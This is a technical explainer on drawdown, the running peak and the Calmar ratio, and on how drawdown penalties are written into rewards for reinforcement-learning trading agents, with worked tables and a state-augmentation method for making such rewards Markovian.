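# Drawdown penalties and the running peak in reinforcement-learning trading and budget agents

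## Drawdown, the running peak and what a trading agent learns from

A drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far. Hedge funds and other investment managers use drawdowns to measure risk, alongside more common measures such as volatility (how widely returns vary around their average). Researchers also use them to train trading agents, which are programs that learn to invest by reinforcement learning, roughly trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Reducing the reward whenever the account falls below its previous high is meant to teach the agent to protect its gains. The same kind of reward could be used to train any agent that manages money, such as one that spends or earns against a budget.

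### One account, six values

An account's wealth is its current value. The running peak is the highest wealth so far, and the drawdown is the running peak minus current wealth. A program tracks the peak with one comparison per step, setting it to the larger of the old peak and current wealth. For example, an account might go through the values 100, 120, 90, 108, 130 and 104.

| Step | Wealth | Running peak | Drawdown (points) | Drawdown (% of peak) | Maximum drawdown so far |
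|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 90 | 120 | 30 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 108 | 120 | 12 | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 130 | 130 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 6 | 104 | 130 | 26 | 20% | 25% |

The maximum drawdown is the largest drawdown recorded so far, here 25%. An investment can have many drawdowns in a period but only one maximum drawdown (CFA Institute, *Sculpting Investment Portfolios*, 2013). The maximum never shrinks, so the new high at step 5 resets the current drawdown to zero but leaves the maximum unchanged. The account ends 4% above its starting value but 20% below its peak, which shows that an account can be in profit and in a sizeable drawdown at the same time.

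Some papers measure drawdown in points and others as a percentage. *Drawdown* (Goldberg and Mahmoud, 2014) defines it in points, as the running maximum minus the current value. *PPO-HRAP* (Duong and Huynh, 2026), a paper on a trading agent, divides that gap by the peak. The choice matters once an account has grown, because a fall of 30 points is 25% of a peak of 120 but only 10% of a peak of 300. Fund managers call the running peak the high-water mark, a term that appears in *The Temporal Dimension of Drawdown* (2015).

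Unlike volatility, drawdown is path-dependent, which means that it depends on the order of the returns. The account above had step returns of +20%, −25%, +20%, +20.4% and −20%. If the two losses come first, the values become 100, 75, 60, 72, 86.4 and 104. The final value and the average and volatility of the step returns are unchanged, but the maximum drawdown is now 40%.

The maximum drawdown also depends on how often someone checks the account. A person who checked the original account only at steps 1, 3 and 5 would see 100, 90 and 130 and report a maximum drawdown of 10%. Goldberg and Mahmoud give the example of a flash crash, a market plunge that reverses within the day. An investor with only daily data would miss it, however long the record.

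Goldberg and Mahmoud argue that the path matters to an investor, even when the end point is the same, because the investor may not reach it. Somebody who trades with borrowed money may have to sell after a deep fall and then miss the recovery, which happened often in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. *A nonlinear optimisation model for constructing minimal drawdown portfolios* (2019) instead treats drawdown as a measure of missed opportunity. In its example, a portfolio peaks at 90 and later stands at 60, so an investor who had sold at the peak could now buy it back and keep 30 in cash.

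Almost nobody sells at the exact top, and CFA Institute's article warns that relying on maximum drawdown alone reflects extreme risk aversion and is relevant only to people who expect to buy and sell at the worst possible times. The warning seems right for an investor who can wait, but it is less convincing for one whose lender or employer will close the account at a set loss.

### The Calmar ratio

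Investors can easily keep drawdown small by holding cash, so they usually compare it with return. The Calmar ratio divides the annualised return by the maximum drawdown over the same period. Terry Young, who ran California Managed Accounts, published it in the trade journal *Futures* in 1991, and the name comes from the firm and its newsletter (CALifornia Managed Accounts Reports). Young used the average annual return and maximum drawdown over the last 36 months, and recalculated the ratio every month. Current versions often use compound growth and whatever period is available.

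If the six values above span one year, the return is 4%, the maximum drawdown is 25% and the Calmar ratio is 0.16. For a realistic comparison, *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (Yerra and Allam, 2026) used an equal-weight holding of 30 large Nasdaq stocks as a benchmark. This benchmark gained about 244% from 2019 to 2023, or roughly 28% a year, with a maximum drawdown of 36.7%, so its Calmar ratio was 0.76.

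The Calmar ratio is sensitive to when the record starts and how long it is. If the six-value record starts one step later, at 120, the maximum drawdown is still 25% but the return becomes a loss, so the ratio turns negative. A longer record has had more time to include a large fall, so Magdon-Ismail and Atiya (2004), in *Maximum Drawdown*, proposed scaling laws for comparing funds with records of different lengths. Without such a correction, Calmar ratios are comparable only over the same dates. An account that has never fallen has no Calmar ratio, because the formula would divide by zero.

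### How a trading agent learns

Reinforcement learning divides a problem into an agent, which makes the choices, and an environment, which is everything else. The standard account is *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a numerical reward and the next state. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

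Duong and Huynh's agent, a typical case, divides an account between cash and SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. Its state each trading day consists of 13 numbers. Nine describe the market, including recent returns and the VIX, an index of expected volatility. The other four describe the account: the share in cash, the share in the fund, the gain since the start, and the current drawdown. The action is a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means everything in the fund and −1 means a bet of the same size against it. The system blends this number with a fixed rule before it trades. The reward is the change in the logarithm of wealth minus several penalties, one of which applies when the drawdown grows.

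In this scheme the account and the reward formula belong to the environment. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, and they always place the reward calculation there. The agent observes only what the designer puts into the state, so the simulator can store a running peak and use it to determine the reward every day without ever passing it to the agent.

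An episode is a stretch of experience with a beginning and an end. Chang (2026), in *Portfolio Optimization Under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a portfolio agent on episodes of 252 steps, about one year of trading days. In a set-up of this kind, the account and its running peak both reset at the start of each episode.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. The designer picks a discount factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies each reward by it once for every step of delay. If the reward is the change in wealth, the rewards on the six-value path are +20, −30, +18, +22 and −26, which sum to 4, the account's gain. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sum becomes 20 − 27 + 14.6 + 16.0 − 17.1, or about 6.6. The sum is higher because the last loss comes late. Chang used 0.99, which discounts much more slowly, but the final reward of a 252-step episode still has only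 about 8% of the weight of the first.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) by its states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, reward function and discount factor. Other texts differ mainly in notation. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto describe this as a restriction on the state, not on the process, so the state has to include anything from the past that makes a difference to the future.

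Real markets satisfy the condition only approximately. A common remedy is to put a window of recent market data into the state and assume that older data add nothing, as *Attention-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* (2025) does. This assumption is only about prices, so the window may still omit parts of the account's own history that the reward depends on.

Most learning methods also estimate a value for each state, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onwards under its policy. The agent compares actions by adding the immediate reward to the value of the state each action is likely to lead to, so a penalty that applies only in later steps can still change its current action.

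### Concave and convex scores

Whether an agent avoids or seeks risk depends on how its score, the total reward it can expect, varies with wealth. For example, an agent with a wealth of 100 might be offered a fair coin toss that leaves it with either 120 or 80. The average outcome is 100, the same as its current wealth.

| Score | At 80 | At 100 | At 120 | Average of the toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
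| Wealth itself (straight line) | 80 | 100 | 120 | 100 | Indifferent |
| Natural logarithm of wealth ÷ 100 (concave) | −0.223 | 0 | 0.182 | −0.020 | Refuses |
| Square of wealth ÷ 100 (convex) | 0.64 | 1 | 1.44 | 1.04 | Accepts |
| Points above 100, otherwise zero (convex, with a kink) | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | Accepts |

A score is concave over a range of wealth if, for any gamble within that range, the score of the average outcome is at least as high as the average of the scores. Its curve bends downward, so each further point of wealth adds less than the one before. The agent with the logarithmic score would give up about 2 points of wealth to avoid the toss, because a guaranteed 98 is as good for it as the gamble. A score is convex if the inequality runs the other way, in which case the curve bends upward and each further point adds more.

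The kinked score is flat below 100, so an agent at 100 loses no score by falling but gains score by rising. It will therefore take bets that lose money on average. For example, a bet might give it a one-in-twenty chance of reaching 120 and otherwise drop it to 80. The average outcome is 82, well below the 100 it already has, but the average score is 1, compared with 0 for staying put. A bet like this, with a small chance of a large gain and usually a loss on average, is a long shot.

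Economists use the same curves to describe people. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, gives the example of a 50–50 gamble to win or lose £5,000. A risk-averse person would decline it even if the prize were slightly larger, while a risk-seeking person would accept it even if the prize were slightly smaller. A single curve can describe risk aversion in some ranges and risk seeking in others. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed such a curve in 1948 to explain why the same people insure their houses and visit casinos.

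Philosophers dispute whether the curvature of a utility curve fully explains people's aversion to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one certain cup to a coin toss between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first but dislikes gambling with a guaranteed cup. A utility curve that flattens out fits the first drinker well but misdescribes the second.

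The dispute has little bearing on an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises its average total reward and has no separate preference for or against risk. Any caution it shows has to come from the reward and the situation it faces. Some agents do have risk aversion built into their objective. Chang, for example, replaced the average with a calculation that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

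### What a drawdown penalty changes

The running peak is irrelevant to an agent rewarded only for gains in wealth. The state of Chang's agent contains the logarithm of its wealth and its previous portfolio weights, but not the peak. Chang reports the agent's maximum drawdown and Calmar ratio, measured afterwards, but does not use them as rewards, so the agent's reward does not depend on a peak it cannot observe.

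Duong and Huynh point out that because drawdown depends on the path, the simulator must carry the running peak and the current drawdown to compute a reward with a drawdown penalty. The agent's own state may still leave out the peak. Yerra and Allam's reward subtracts a charge for the distance below the running peak, but their agent's listed state has 421 numbers covering cash, share prices, holdings, technical indicators and news scores, and the peak is not among them. These numbers are enough to calculate that the agent's wealth is 104, but not whether its peak was 104 or 130, and so whether its drawdown is zero or 20%. The designer of an agent with a drawdown reward must therefore decide before training starts what the agent has to remember about its past.

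The penalty also distorts the score. At step 3 of the six-value account, wealth is 90 and the peak is 120. One agent might hold cash and accept the 25% drawdown, while another might stake much of what is left on a long shot at getting back to 120. Both may have learned from rewards that their designers meant to discourage risk. The difference can depend on whether the penalty keeps growing as the account falls further, which raises the other question of which penalties make an agent gamble when it is far below its peak.

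## How maximum-drawdown and Calmar rewards are written

Most drawdown rewards consist of a gain, such as the change in the logarithm of wealth, minus a penalty multiplied by a weight. The weight sets how much gain the agent should give up to avoid the penalty. The designs differ mainly in the penalty, and two similar-looking penalties can rank the same pair of accounts in opposite orders.

The formulas below use Wₜ for wealth at step t, Mₜ for the running peak and dₜ = (Mₜ − Wₜ) ÷ Mₜ for the drawdown as a fraction of the peak. For the account values 100, 120, 90, 108, 130 and 104, the drawdowns are 0, 0, 0.25, 0.10, 0 and 0.20.

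### Paying at the end or along the way

The most direct design gives no reward until the episode ends, then gives either the Calmar ratio or the total return minus a weighted maximum drawdown. This reward matches the designer's goal exactly, but an agent that trades daily for a year makes about 250 decisions and receives only one number, which doesn't show which decision caused the worst fall. Discounting weakens the signal further.

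A common remedy is to spread the penalty across the steps. If Dₜ is the maximum drawdown up to step t, the penalty at step t is Dₜ − Dₜ₋₁. The intermediate values cancel in the sum, so the total penalty equals the final maximum drawdown. In the six-value account, the penalty is 0.25 at step 3 and zero at every other step.

The Calmar ratio works the same way. Dividing the return since the start by the maximum drawdown so far gives −0.40 at step 3, then 0.32, 1.20 and 0.16. The ratio is undefined before the first fall, so the designer has to choose a starting value. If that value is zero, the rewards are the changes in the ratio, −0.40, +0.72, +0.88 and −1.04, which sum to the final ratio of 0.16.

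The two versions are equivalent only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty of 0.25 counts as 0.225 when the agent receives it at step 3 but as 0.164 when it receives it at the end. Giving the penalty in increments therefore penalizes early falls more than late ones.

Splitting the penalty into instalments also leaves most steps without any drawdown signal. The 20% fall at step 6 brings no penalty because the account already has a maximum drawdown of 25%. Later falls also bring no penalty unless the drawdown exceeds 25%.

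### Level and increase penalties

A level penalty subtracts dₜ from the reward at every step. Yerra and Allam penalize the distance below the running peak this way. An increase penalty subtracts max(0, dₜ − dₜ₋₁), so it applies only on steps where the drawdown grows, as in Duong and Huynh's agent. Designers can also square either penalty. In *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, Abbade and Costa (2026) square the increase, multiply it by a weight, and subtract the result from a step-by-step version of the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility).

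The table shows the results of each form for the six-value account and for the same five returns reordered so that both losses come first, which gives account values of 100, 75, 60, 72, 86.4 and 104. All totals are undiscounted.

| Form | Charge at step t | Original order | Losses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum drawdown, at the end | final D, once | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Maximum drawdown, in instalments | Dₜ − Dₜ₋₁ | 0.25 | 0.40 |
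| Level penalty, linear | dₜ | 0.55 | 1.07 |
| Level penalty, squared | dₜ² | 0.1125 | 0.319 |
| Increase penalty, linear | max(0, dₜ − dₜ₋₁) | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Increase penalty, squared | max(0, dₜ − dₜ₋₁)² | 0.1025 | 0.085 |
| Calmar ratio (higher is better) | return ÷ final D, once | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Maximum drawdown measures only depth. If the original account had stayed at 90 for ten more steps before recovering, its maximum drawdown and both increase penalties would be the same, but the linear level penalty would rise from 0.55 to 3.05. A level penalty therefore depends on duration as well as depth. Squaring the drawdown at each step gives depth more weight, so one step at 20% adds the same penalty as four steps at 10%, instead of two.

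A penalty on each increase in drawdown accumulates over repeated falls, and partial recoveries do not reduce it. An account that goes through 100, 90, 95, 90, 95 and 90 has a maximum drawdown of 0.10, but its drawdown increases three times, by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, for a total of 0.20.

Squaring each increase in drawdown makes the penalty depend on how fast the account falls. From a peak of 100, a single fall of 10 points gives a penalty of 0.10² = 0.01. Two falls of 5 points give 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, half as much, although the account ends at the same value. Splitting a fall into n equal steps divides the penalty by n, so a slide of 1 point a day for 25 days gives a penalty of 0.0025, compared with 0.0625 for a one-day crash of 25 points. This may suit a designer who fears sudden losses, but it gives little protection against a slow decline.

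Putting both losses first raises the maximum drawdown and roughly doubles or triples the level penalties, but it lowers both increase penalties. The 20% loss now takes the account from 75 to 60, a drop of 15% of the peak of 100. In the original order, it takes the account from 130 to 104, a drop of 20% of a new peak. An increase penalty is therefore smaller for the same percentage loss when the account is already far below its peak.

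The weights are not comparable across forms either. For the penalty on the original account to total 0.25, the weight would have to be 1 on the maximum drawdown, 0.45 on the linear levels, or about 2.4 on the squared increases. Abbade and Costa set the weight with an automatic search that chose settings by Sharpe ratio, and they note that the chosen settings can increase drawdowns while improving that ratio. This is unsurprising, since nothing in the search favoured a heavy drawdown penalty.

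Some designs multiply a return term by a drawdown term instead of subtracting a drawdown penalty. *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward by Wu and colleagues of the form k ÷ (1 + e^(−r)) × (e^α − e^d), where r is the return, d the drawdown, α the drawdown the designer will tolerate and k a constant. The second factor turns negative once d exceeds α. If d is the maximum drawdown so far, which a recovery cannot reduce, a loss can then score higher than a gain. With k = 1, α = 0.20 and d = 0.25, a 5% gain scores −0.0321, while a 5% loss that sets no new maximum scores −0.0305. Using the current drawdown for d avoids this in the example, because the gain then also reduces d.

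### Smoothed substitutes

The maximum drawdown depends only on wealth at a peak and a trough, so a small change in wealth at any other time doesn't affect it. Gradient-based training therefore gets no signal from those other times. *FR-LUX* (Zhang, 2025), which presents a method for managing portfolios with trading costs, smooths the running drawdown to keep the penalty differentiable everywhere.

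A standard way to smooth a maximum is to replace it with (1 ÷ β) × ln(sum of e^(β × dₜ)), where β controls the sharpness. For the six drawdowns, β = 50 gives 0.252, close to the true 0.25. With β = 10 the result is 0.323, which overstates the maximum, but the fall at step 6 supplies 29% of the slope, compared with none under the exact maximum. Lowering β therefore gives a more informative signal but a less accurate estimate of the maximum.

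Smoothing is not always necessary. Zhang's method builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm that needs only the reward's value, not its slope. With PPO, the main benefit of a smoothed penalty is probably that more steps affect it. Zhang also offers an alternative penalty, conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. It requires no running peak when applied to one-period losses.

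### Dividing by the drawdown

Dividing by drawdown causes two further problems when the Calmar ratio is used as a reward. First, an agent that gains 1% with a maximum drawdown of 0.1% scores 10, and halving the drawdown to 0.05% doubles the score to 20. A designer can limit this effect by setting a minimum for the denominator. With a minimum of 5%, both accounts score 0.2. Second, a one-year Calmar ratio is never below −1, however large the loss, because an account's percentage loss from its starting value can't exceed its maximum drawdown.

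The other problem is that an agent rewarded with the Calmar ratio after each episode learns to maximise the average ratio, not the average return divided by the average maximum drawdown. For example, a steady strategy might return 10% every year with a maximum drawdown of 10%. A riskier one might return 4% with a maximum drawdown of 1% in half of all years, and lose 10% with a maximum drawdown of 40% in the other half.

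| Strategy | Average return | Average maximum drawdown | Average of the ratios | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Riskier | −3% | 20.5% | 1.88 | −0.15 |

The riskier strategy loses money on average, but the agent chooses it because its good years score 4 and its bad years only −0.25. Subtracting a weighted maximum drawdown avoids this problem, since the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages. With a weight of 1, the steady strategy scores zero and the riskier one −0.235.

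### Longer episodes have larger drawdowns

How fast the maximum drawdown grows over an episode depends on whether the account tends to gain or lose. *On the maximum drawdown of a Brownian motion* (Magdon-Ismail, Atiya and colleagues, 2004) works this out for Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate periods are independent and normally distributed. Here the path is the logarithm of wealth, μ is its drift (average change per year), σ is its yearly volatility and T is the episode's length in years.

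| Drift | Expected maximum drawdown for large T | Effect of making the episode four times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | (σ² ÷ 2μ) × (ln(2μ²T ÷ σ²) + 0.577) | Adds a fixed amount, 0.69σ² ÷ μ |
| Zero | 1.25 × σ × √T | Doubles it |
| Negative | roughly the size of μ × T | Roughly quadruples it |

The constant 0.577 in the first row comes from *Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion with Positive Drift* (Bermin and Holm, 2025), which replaced a numerical estimate with an exact expression. The paper also explains why the expected maximum drawdown grows slowly with the length of the record. An account with positive drift keeps reaching new peaks, so a long record resembles a series of separate drawdowns, and the maximum is the largest of them. In the paper's approximation, the drawdowns average σ² ÷ 2μ in size, and a record of length T contains T ÷ (σ² ÷ 2μ²) of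 them. The expected size of the largest of n such drawdowns is the average size times (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), a sum that grows roughly as the logarithm of n.

Bermin and Holm's example resembles the S&P 500, with a drift of 0.1 and a volatility of 0.2. The average drawdown is then 0.2, and a ten-year record contains about five drawdowns. The formula in the table gives an expected maximum drawdown, in log wealth, of 0.44 after 10 years and 0.90 after 100, or falls of about 35% and 59%. Individual records vary widely. Bermin and Holm calculate a one-in-ten chance that the maximum drawdown exceeds 52.3% within 10 years, and 70.5% within 100.

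Expected maximum drawdown grows with episode length but annualised return does not, so the same strategy has a lower Calmar ratio over a longer episode. Dividing the drift by the expected maximum drawdown gives about 0.23 for 10 years and 0.11 for 100. Magdon-Ismail and Atiya designed their scaling laws to correct for this, and CFA Institute calls the result the "normalized Calmar ratio". Without this correction, a penalty weight that works for one-year episodes may be wrong for longer ones. Long episodes probably also penalise an agent heavily early in training, if it still loses money on average and so falls in the bottom row of the table.

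The designer can instead use a fixed window, as Young did. *Diversified reward-risk parity in portfolio construction* (2021) uses a six-month window to choose portfolios and the whole record to evaluate them.

Level and increase penalties depend on the number of steps as well as on calendar time. Moving from weekly to daily steps multiplies the sum of levels by about five, because the sum has five times as many terms. For a random path without drift, the linear increase penalty roughly doubles, because daily steps capture small reversals that weekly steps miss, while the squared increase penalty stays about the same.

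### From the Sharpe ratio to expected maximum drawdown

Researchers trained trading agents on other ratios before they tried drawdown. Moody and Saffell (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, rewarded trading systems for profit, the Sharpe ratio and a "differential" Sharpe ratio suited to learning after every step. They used recurrent reinforcement learning, in which the system's previous position is one of its inputs. *Agent Inspired Trading Using Recurrent Reinforcement Learning and LSTM Neural Networks* (2017) explains that such methods derive a policy without first learning the value of each state. Training follows the slope of the performance measure directly, so the measure has to be differentiable.

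The differential Sharpe ratio solves the problem of late reward. The program keeps a moving average A of returns and a moving average B of squared returns, so the Sharpe ratio is A ÷ √(B − A²). The reward for a new return R is the rate at which that return begins to change the ratio:

(B × (R − A) − ½ × A × (R² − B)) ÷ (B − A²)^(3/2)

For an account with an average daily return of 0.1% and a volatility of 1%, a gain of 2% gives a reward of 1.77 and a loss of 2% gives −2.27. Very large gains, however, count against the agent because they raise volatility more than they raise the average. A gain of 20% gives a reward of only 0.15, and a gain of 25% gives −6.05.

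The downside deviation ratio removes this oddity by replacing volatility with the square root of the average squared loss, counting gains as zero. Moody and Saffell (2001) helped to establish its differential form in *Learning to trade via direct reinforcement*. With an average return of 0.1% and a downside deviation of 1%, a gain of 25% now produces a reward of about 25, and a loss of 2% produces a reward of −2.25. Saffell (2005), in *Knowledge Discovery for Time Series*, trained systems on each ratio in simulated markets and compared the systems' maximum drawdowns.

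Almahdi and Yang (2017), in *An adaptive portfolio trading system*, included drawdown in the objective by training a recurrent system on the Calmar ratio to trade a portfolio of exchange-traded funds. According to *An Automated Portfolio Trading System with Feature Preprocessing and Recurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the system produced a trading signal for each asset, and a separate formula turned the signals into portfolio weights. Almahdi and Yang argue that large drawdowns usually lead investors to withdraw their money, so decisions based on drawdown should be very different from those based on volatility. To make the objective differentiable, they replaced the observed maximum drawdown with the expected maximum drawdown from Magdon-Ismail and Atiya's work.

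After this substitution, the agent learns from an expected maximum drawdown that depends only on the mean, the volatility and the length of the record. It is therefore the same for both orders of the six-value account, although their actual maximum drawdowns differ. In an example from MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, the formula gives a fund an expected maximum drawdown of 15.45%, while its actual maximum drawdown was 18.13%. The two can differ because the formula estimates an average over many possible paths.

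For an account with positive drift, dividing μ by the formula in the table gives a Calmar ratio of 2S² ÷ (ln(2S²T) + 0.577), where S = μ ÷ σ is the yearly Sharpe ratio. Over ten years, a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a Calmar ratio of 0.23, and a Sharpe ratio of 1 to 0.56. Except over short records, the Calmar ratio rises with the Sharpe ratio, so in this model a Calmar objective based on expected drawdown ranks strategies in the same order as the Sharpe ratio does. Almahdi and Yang nevertheless report higher returns from this objective than from the Sharpe ratio. If the advantage is real, it probably comes from how the objective scales each learning step, since the objective contains no information about the order of returns.

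Some recent work leaves drawdown out of the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, Liu and Yang (2025) judge their portfolios partly by average return divided by maximum drawdown, which they call the Sterling ratio. But they describe minimising maximum drawdown as "cumbersome" and offer the differential downside deviation ratio as the matching reward. They point out that their evaluation ratios are not additive, so an agent cannot collect them as a sum of step rewards. The differential version gives a reward at every step and needs only two moving averages. It also makes better use of their ten years of monthly returns, about 120 observations, because every losing month affects the downside deviation, whereas the maximum drawdown depends on a single peak and trough.

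Replacing maximum drawdown with downside deviation still changes the goal. Liu and Yang call one of the moving averages an average of the "squared drawdown", but it averages squared one-month losses and does not use the running peak. In the six-value account, the squared losses sum to 0.1025, the same as the squared increase penalty, because both losses start from a peak. When the losses come first, the sum stays at 0.1025 even though the maximum drawdown rises to 40%. Downside deviation is a reasonable choice for a designer who wants fewer and smaller losses, but it does not distinguish consecutive losses from losses with a recovery in between.

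## Why the agent must observe its running peak

An agent with a wealth of 100 points has one decision left before its episode ends. It can take or refuse a bet that wins 22 points or loses 20 with equal chance. Its score is final wealth minus maximum drawdown, both in points. The bet gains 1 point on average, but whether the agent should take it depends on how its wealth reached 100.

Suppose the account went through 90, 60 and 100. The running peak is 100 and the maximum drawdown is 30. Losing the bet would leave the account at 80, which is 20 below the peak, so the maximum drawdown would stay at 30. The bet adds no drawdown penalty and is worth +1, so the agent should take it.

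Now suppose the account went through 120, 90 and 100. The maximum drawdown is again 30, but the peak is 120. A loss would leave the account 40 below its peak and raise the maximum drawdown by 10 points. A loss happens half the time, so the penalty increases by 5 points on average. The bet is worth −4, and the agent should refuse it.

An agent that observes only its wealth sees 100 in both histories, so it can't take the bet in one and refuse it in the other. If the two histories are equally common, always taking the bet loses 1.5 points on average, so the agent does best by always refusing, which averages zero. An agent that also observes the peak averages +0.5. More training doesn't close this gap, because it only teaches the agent which history is more common. The agent should switch to always taking the bet once the history with the lower peak makes up more than 80% of cases. If that share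 changes after training, the learned policy may become wrong.

Adding the peak isn't quite enough for this score. An account that went through 120, 80 and 100 also has a wealth of 100 and a peak of 120, but its maximum drawdown is already 40. A loss would only match that drawdown, so the bet is worth +1 again.

The other drawdown rewards produce different results for the same three accounts. The table shows the value of taking the bet compared with refusing it. All penalties are linear, measured in points, and have a weight of 1.

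| Penalty | Peak 100, maximum 30 | Peak 120, maximum 30 | Peak 120, maximum 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum drawdown | +1 | −4 | +1 |
| Level penalty | −9 | +1 | +1 |
| Increase penalty | −9 | −9 | −9 |

Under the level penalty, an agent at its peak should refuse a bet that an agent 20 points below its peak should accept. At the peak, a loss creates a drawdown of 20, and a win has no drawdown to remove. For the agent below its peak, a win removes a drawdown of 20 and a loss adds another 20, so the changes in the penalty cancel out on average.

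If the designer measures drawdown in points, a loss of 20 points always deepens the drawdown by 20 points, wherever the peak is. The increase penalty therefore just penalizes losses, and calculating it requires the peak only if the designer measures drawdown as a percentage.

### Risk within the recorded maximum costs nothing

In the account with a peak of 100 and a maximum drawdown of 30, the agent can lose up to 30 points from the peak without any drawdown penalty. Each point lost lowers its score by one until wealth reaches 70, and by two below that, because the maximum drawdown also grows. Between 70 and 100 the score is linear in wealth, so the agent is indifferent to a fair toss for 25 points and accepts any bet in that range that gains on average.

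An agent with a peak of 100 and no drawdown so far is much more cautious, because losing the bet would add 20 points of drawdown, which makes the bet worth −9 instead of +1. An early fall of 30 points therefore makes the agent take more risk, even after it has fully recovered, as long as later drawdowns stay within 30 points.

This may be right for a manager whose clients look only at the worst fall on record. But a designer who expects an agent to become careful after a crash will find that it becomes less careful. A level penalty avoids this problem because it applies at every step the account is below its peak.

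The best action also depends on the time left. An agent with many good bets ahead may accept a first drawdown that it would refuse on the last step, because later falls of the same depth will then add no further penalty.

### Turning a score about the past into a step reward

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, give a general way to handle scores of this kind. They start from a process that produces a raw reward at every step, and from an objective f, which can be any function of the whole sequence of raw rewards. Examples are the largest reward, the smallest reward and the Sharpe ratio. They then build an ordinary Markov decision process from three parts:

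- an extra state h, a set of numbers that summarises the raw rewards so far
- an update rule, which computes the new h from the old h and the latest raw reward
- a new reward, equal to the change in f since the previous step, which must also be computable from the old h and the latest raw reward

The agent observes an augmented state, which consists of its ordinary state and the running peak h. The designer adds a layer of code between the environment and the training algorithm without changing either.

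Their theorem is that any policy on the augmented state has the same expected total reward in the new process as its expected value of f in the original one. Within an episode, the changes in f add up to the final f if f starts at zero, just as increases in maximum drawdown add up to its final value. The raw rewards determine h and the new rewards, so each original episode corresponds to exactly one augmented episode. The expectations are equal because the probability of an augmented episode is the sum of the probabilities of the original episodes that correspond to it.

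Since this holds for every policy, the best policy in the new process is also the best for the original objective. The new process is an ordinary Markov decision process, so known convergence guarantees apply to it, such as those for Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state. Nägele and colleagues prove the result for undiscounted rewards. With discounting, the total also depends on when the changes occur.

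Some h always exists, because h can be the complete list of past rewards. But that list grows at every step, and a neural network usually needs a fixed-size input. Nägele and colleagues show that a fixed size is enough if f depends only on the number of steps and k running quantities, each of which the program can update from its old value and the latest reward. In that case h needs at most k + 1 numbers.

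According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), Bäuerle and Ott replaced the history with a running total in 2011 to optimise conditional value at risk. They added the costs accumulated so far to the state, so they could search only policies that depend on the current augmented state rather than all policies that depend on the full history. Later work extended the method to other risk measures.

### The update rules for drawdown

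For a trading agent the raw reward is the gain, meaning the change in wealth over one step. The new drawdown is the old peak minus the new wealth, or zero if the account has reached a new high. The old peak minus the new wealth equals the old drawdown minus the gain, which gives three rules:

new drawdown = max(0, old drawdown − gain)

new maximum = max(old maximum, new drawdown)

reward = gain − (new maximum − old maximum)

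For the six-value account 100, 120, 90, 108, 130 and 104, they produce the following.

| Step | Gain | Drawdown | Maximum so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +20 | 0 | 0 | +20 |
| 3 | −30 | 30 | 30 | −60 |
| 4 | +18 | 12 | 30 | +18 |
| 5 | +22 | 0 | 30 | +22 |
| 6 | −26 | 26 | 30 | −26 |

The rewards sum to −26, which is the account's gain of 4 minus its maximum drawdown of 30. The program needs the same two numbers whether the account has a week of history or twenty years, and it never has to look back at earlier values.

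Nägele and colleagues use the drawdown rule for a different purpose. One of their objectives is the highest running total reached in an episode, and its h is the gap between the highest total so far and the current one. The reward for each step is max(0, gain − old gap), the amount by which the step raises the highest total. They use this objective for search problems in which only the best solution found along the way counts. On one of these problems, simplifying diagrams of quantum processes, an agent with the ordinary cumulative reward needed about twice as many training steps to reach the best performance.

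The search agent and a drawdown agent thus have the same memory but opposite incentives. The search agent is rewarded for new highs and not penalised for falls, which helps it explore. Nägele and colleagues also found that it learned slowly at first in episodes of many hundreds of steps, perhaps because the reward was zero on almost every step. Maximum-drawdown instalments are also zero on most steps, so they may slow learning in a similar way, although the agent can still learn from the gain in the reward.

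### How much memory each reward needs

The table lists what the agent must observe besides its current wealth and the market data. The agent can use the current drawdown instead of the peak, since either can be computed from the other and current wealth.

| Reward | Required memory |
|---|---|
| Change in wealth | None |
| Level penalty | Running peak |
| Increase penalty, in points | None |
| Increase penalty, as a percentage of the peak | Running peak |
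| Maximum drawdown | Running peak and maximum drawdown so far |
| Smoothed maximum drawdown | Running peak and the running sum of e^(β × drawdown) |
| Calmar ratio | Running peak, maximum drawdown so far, starting wealth and time elapsed |
| Sharpe ratio | Average return, average squared return and number of returns |

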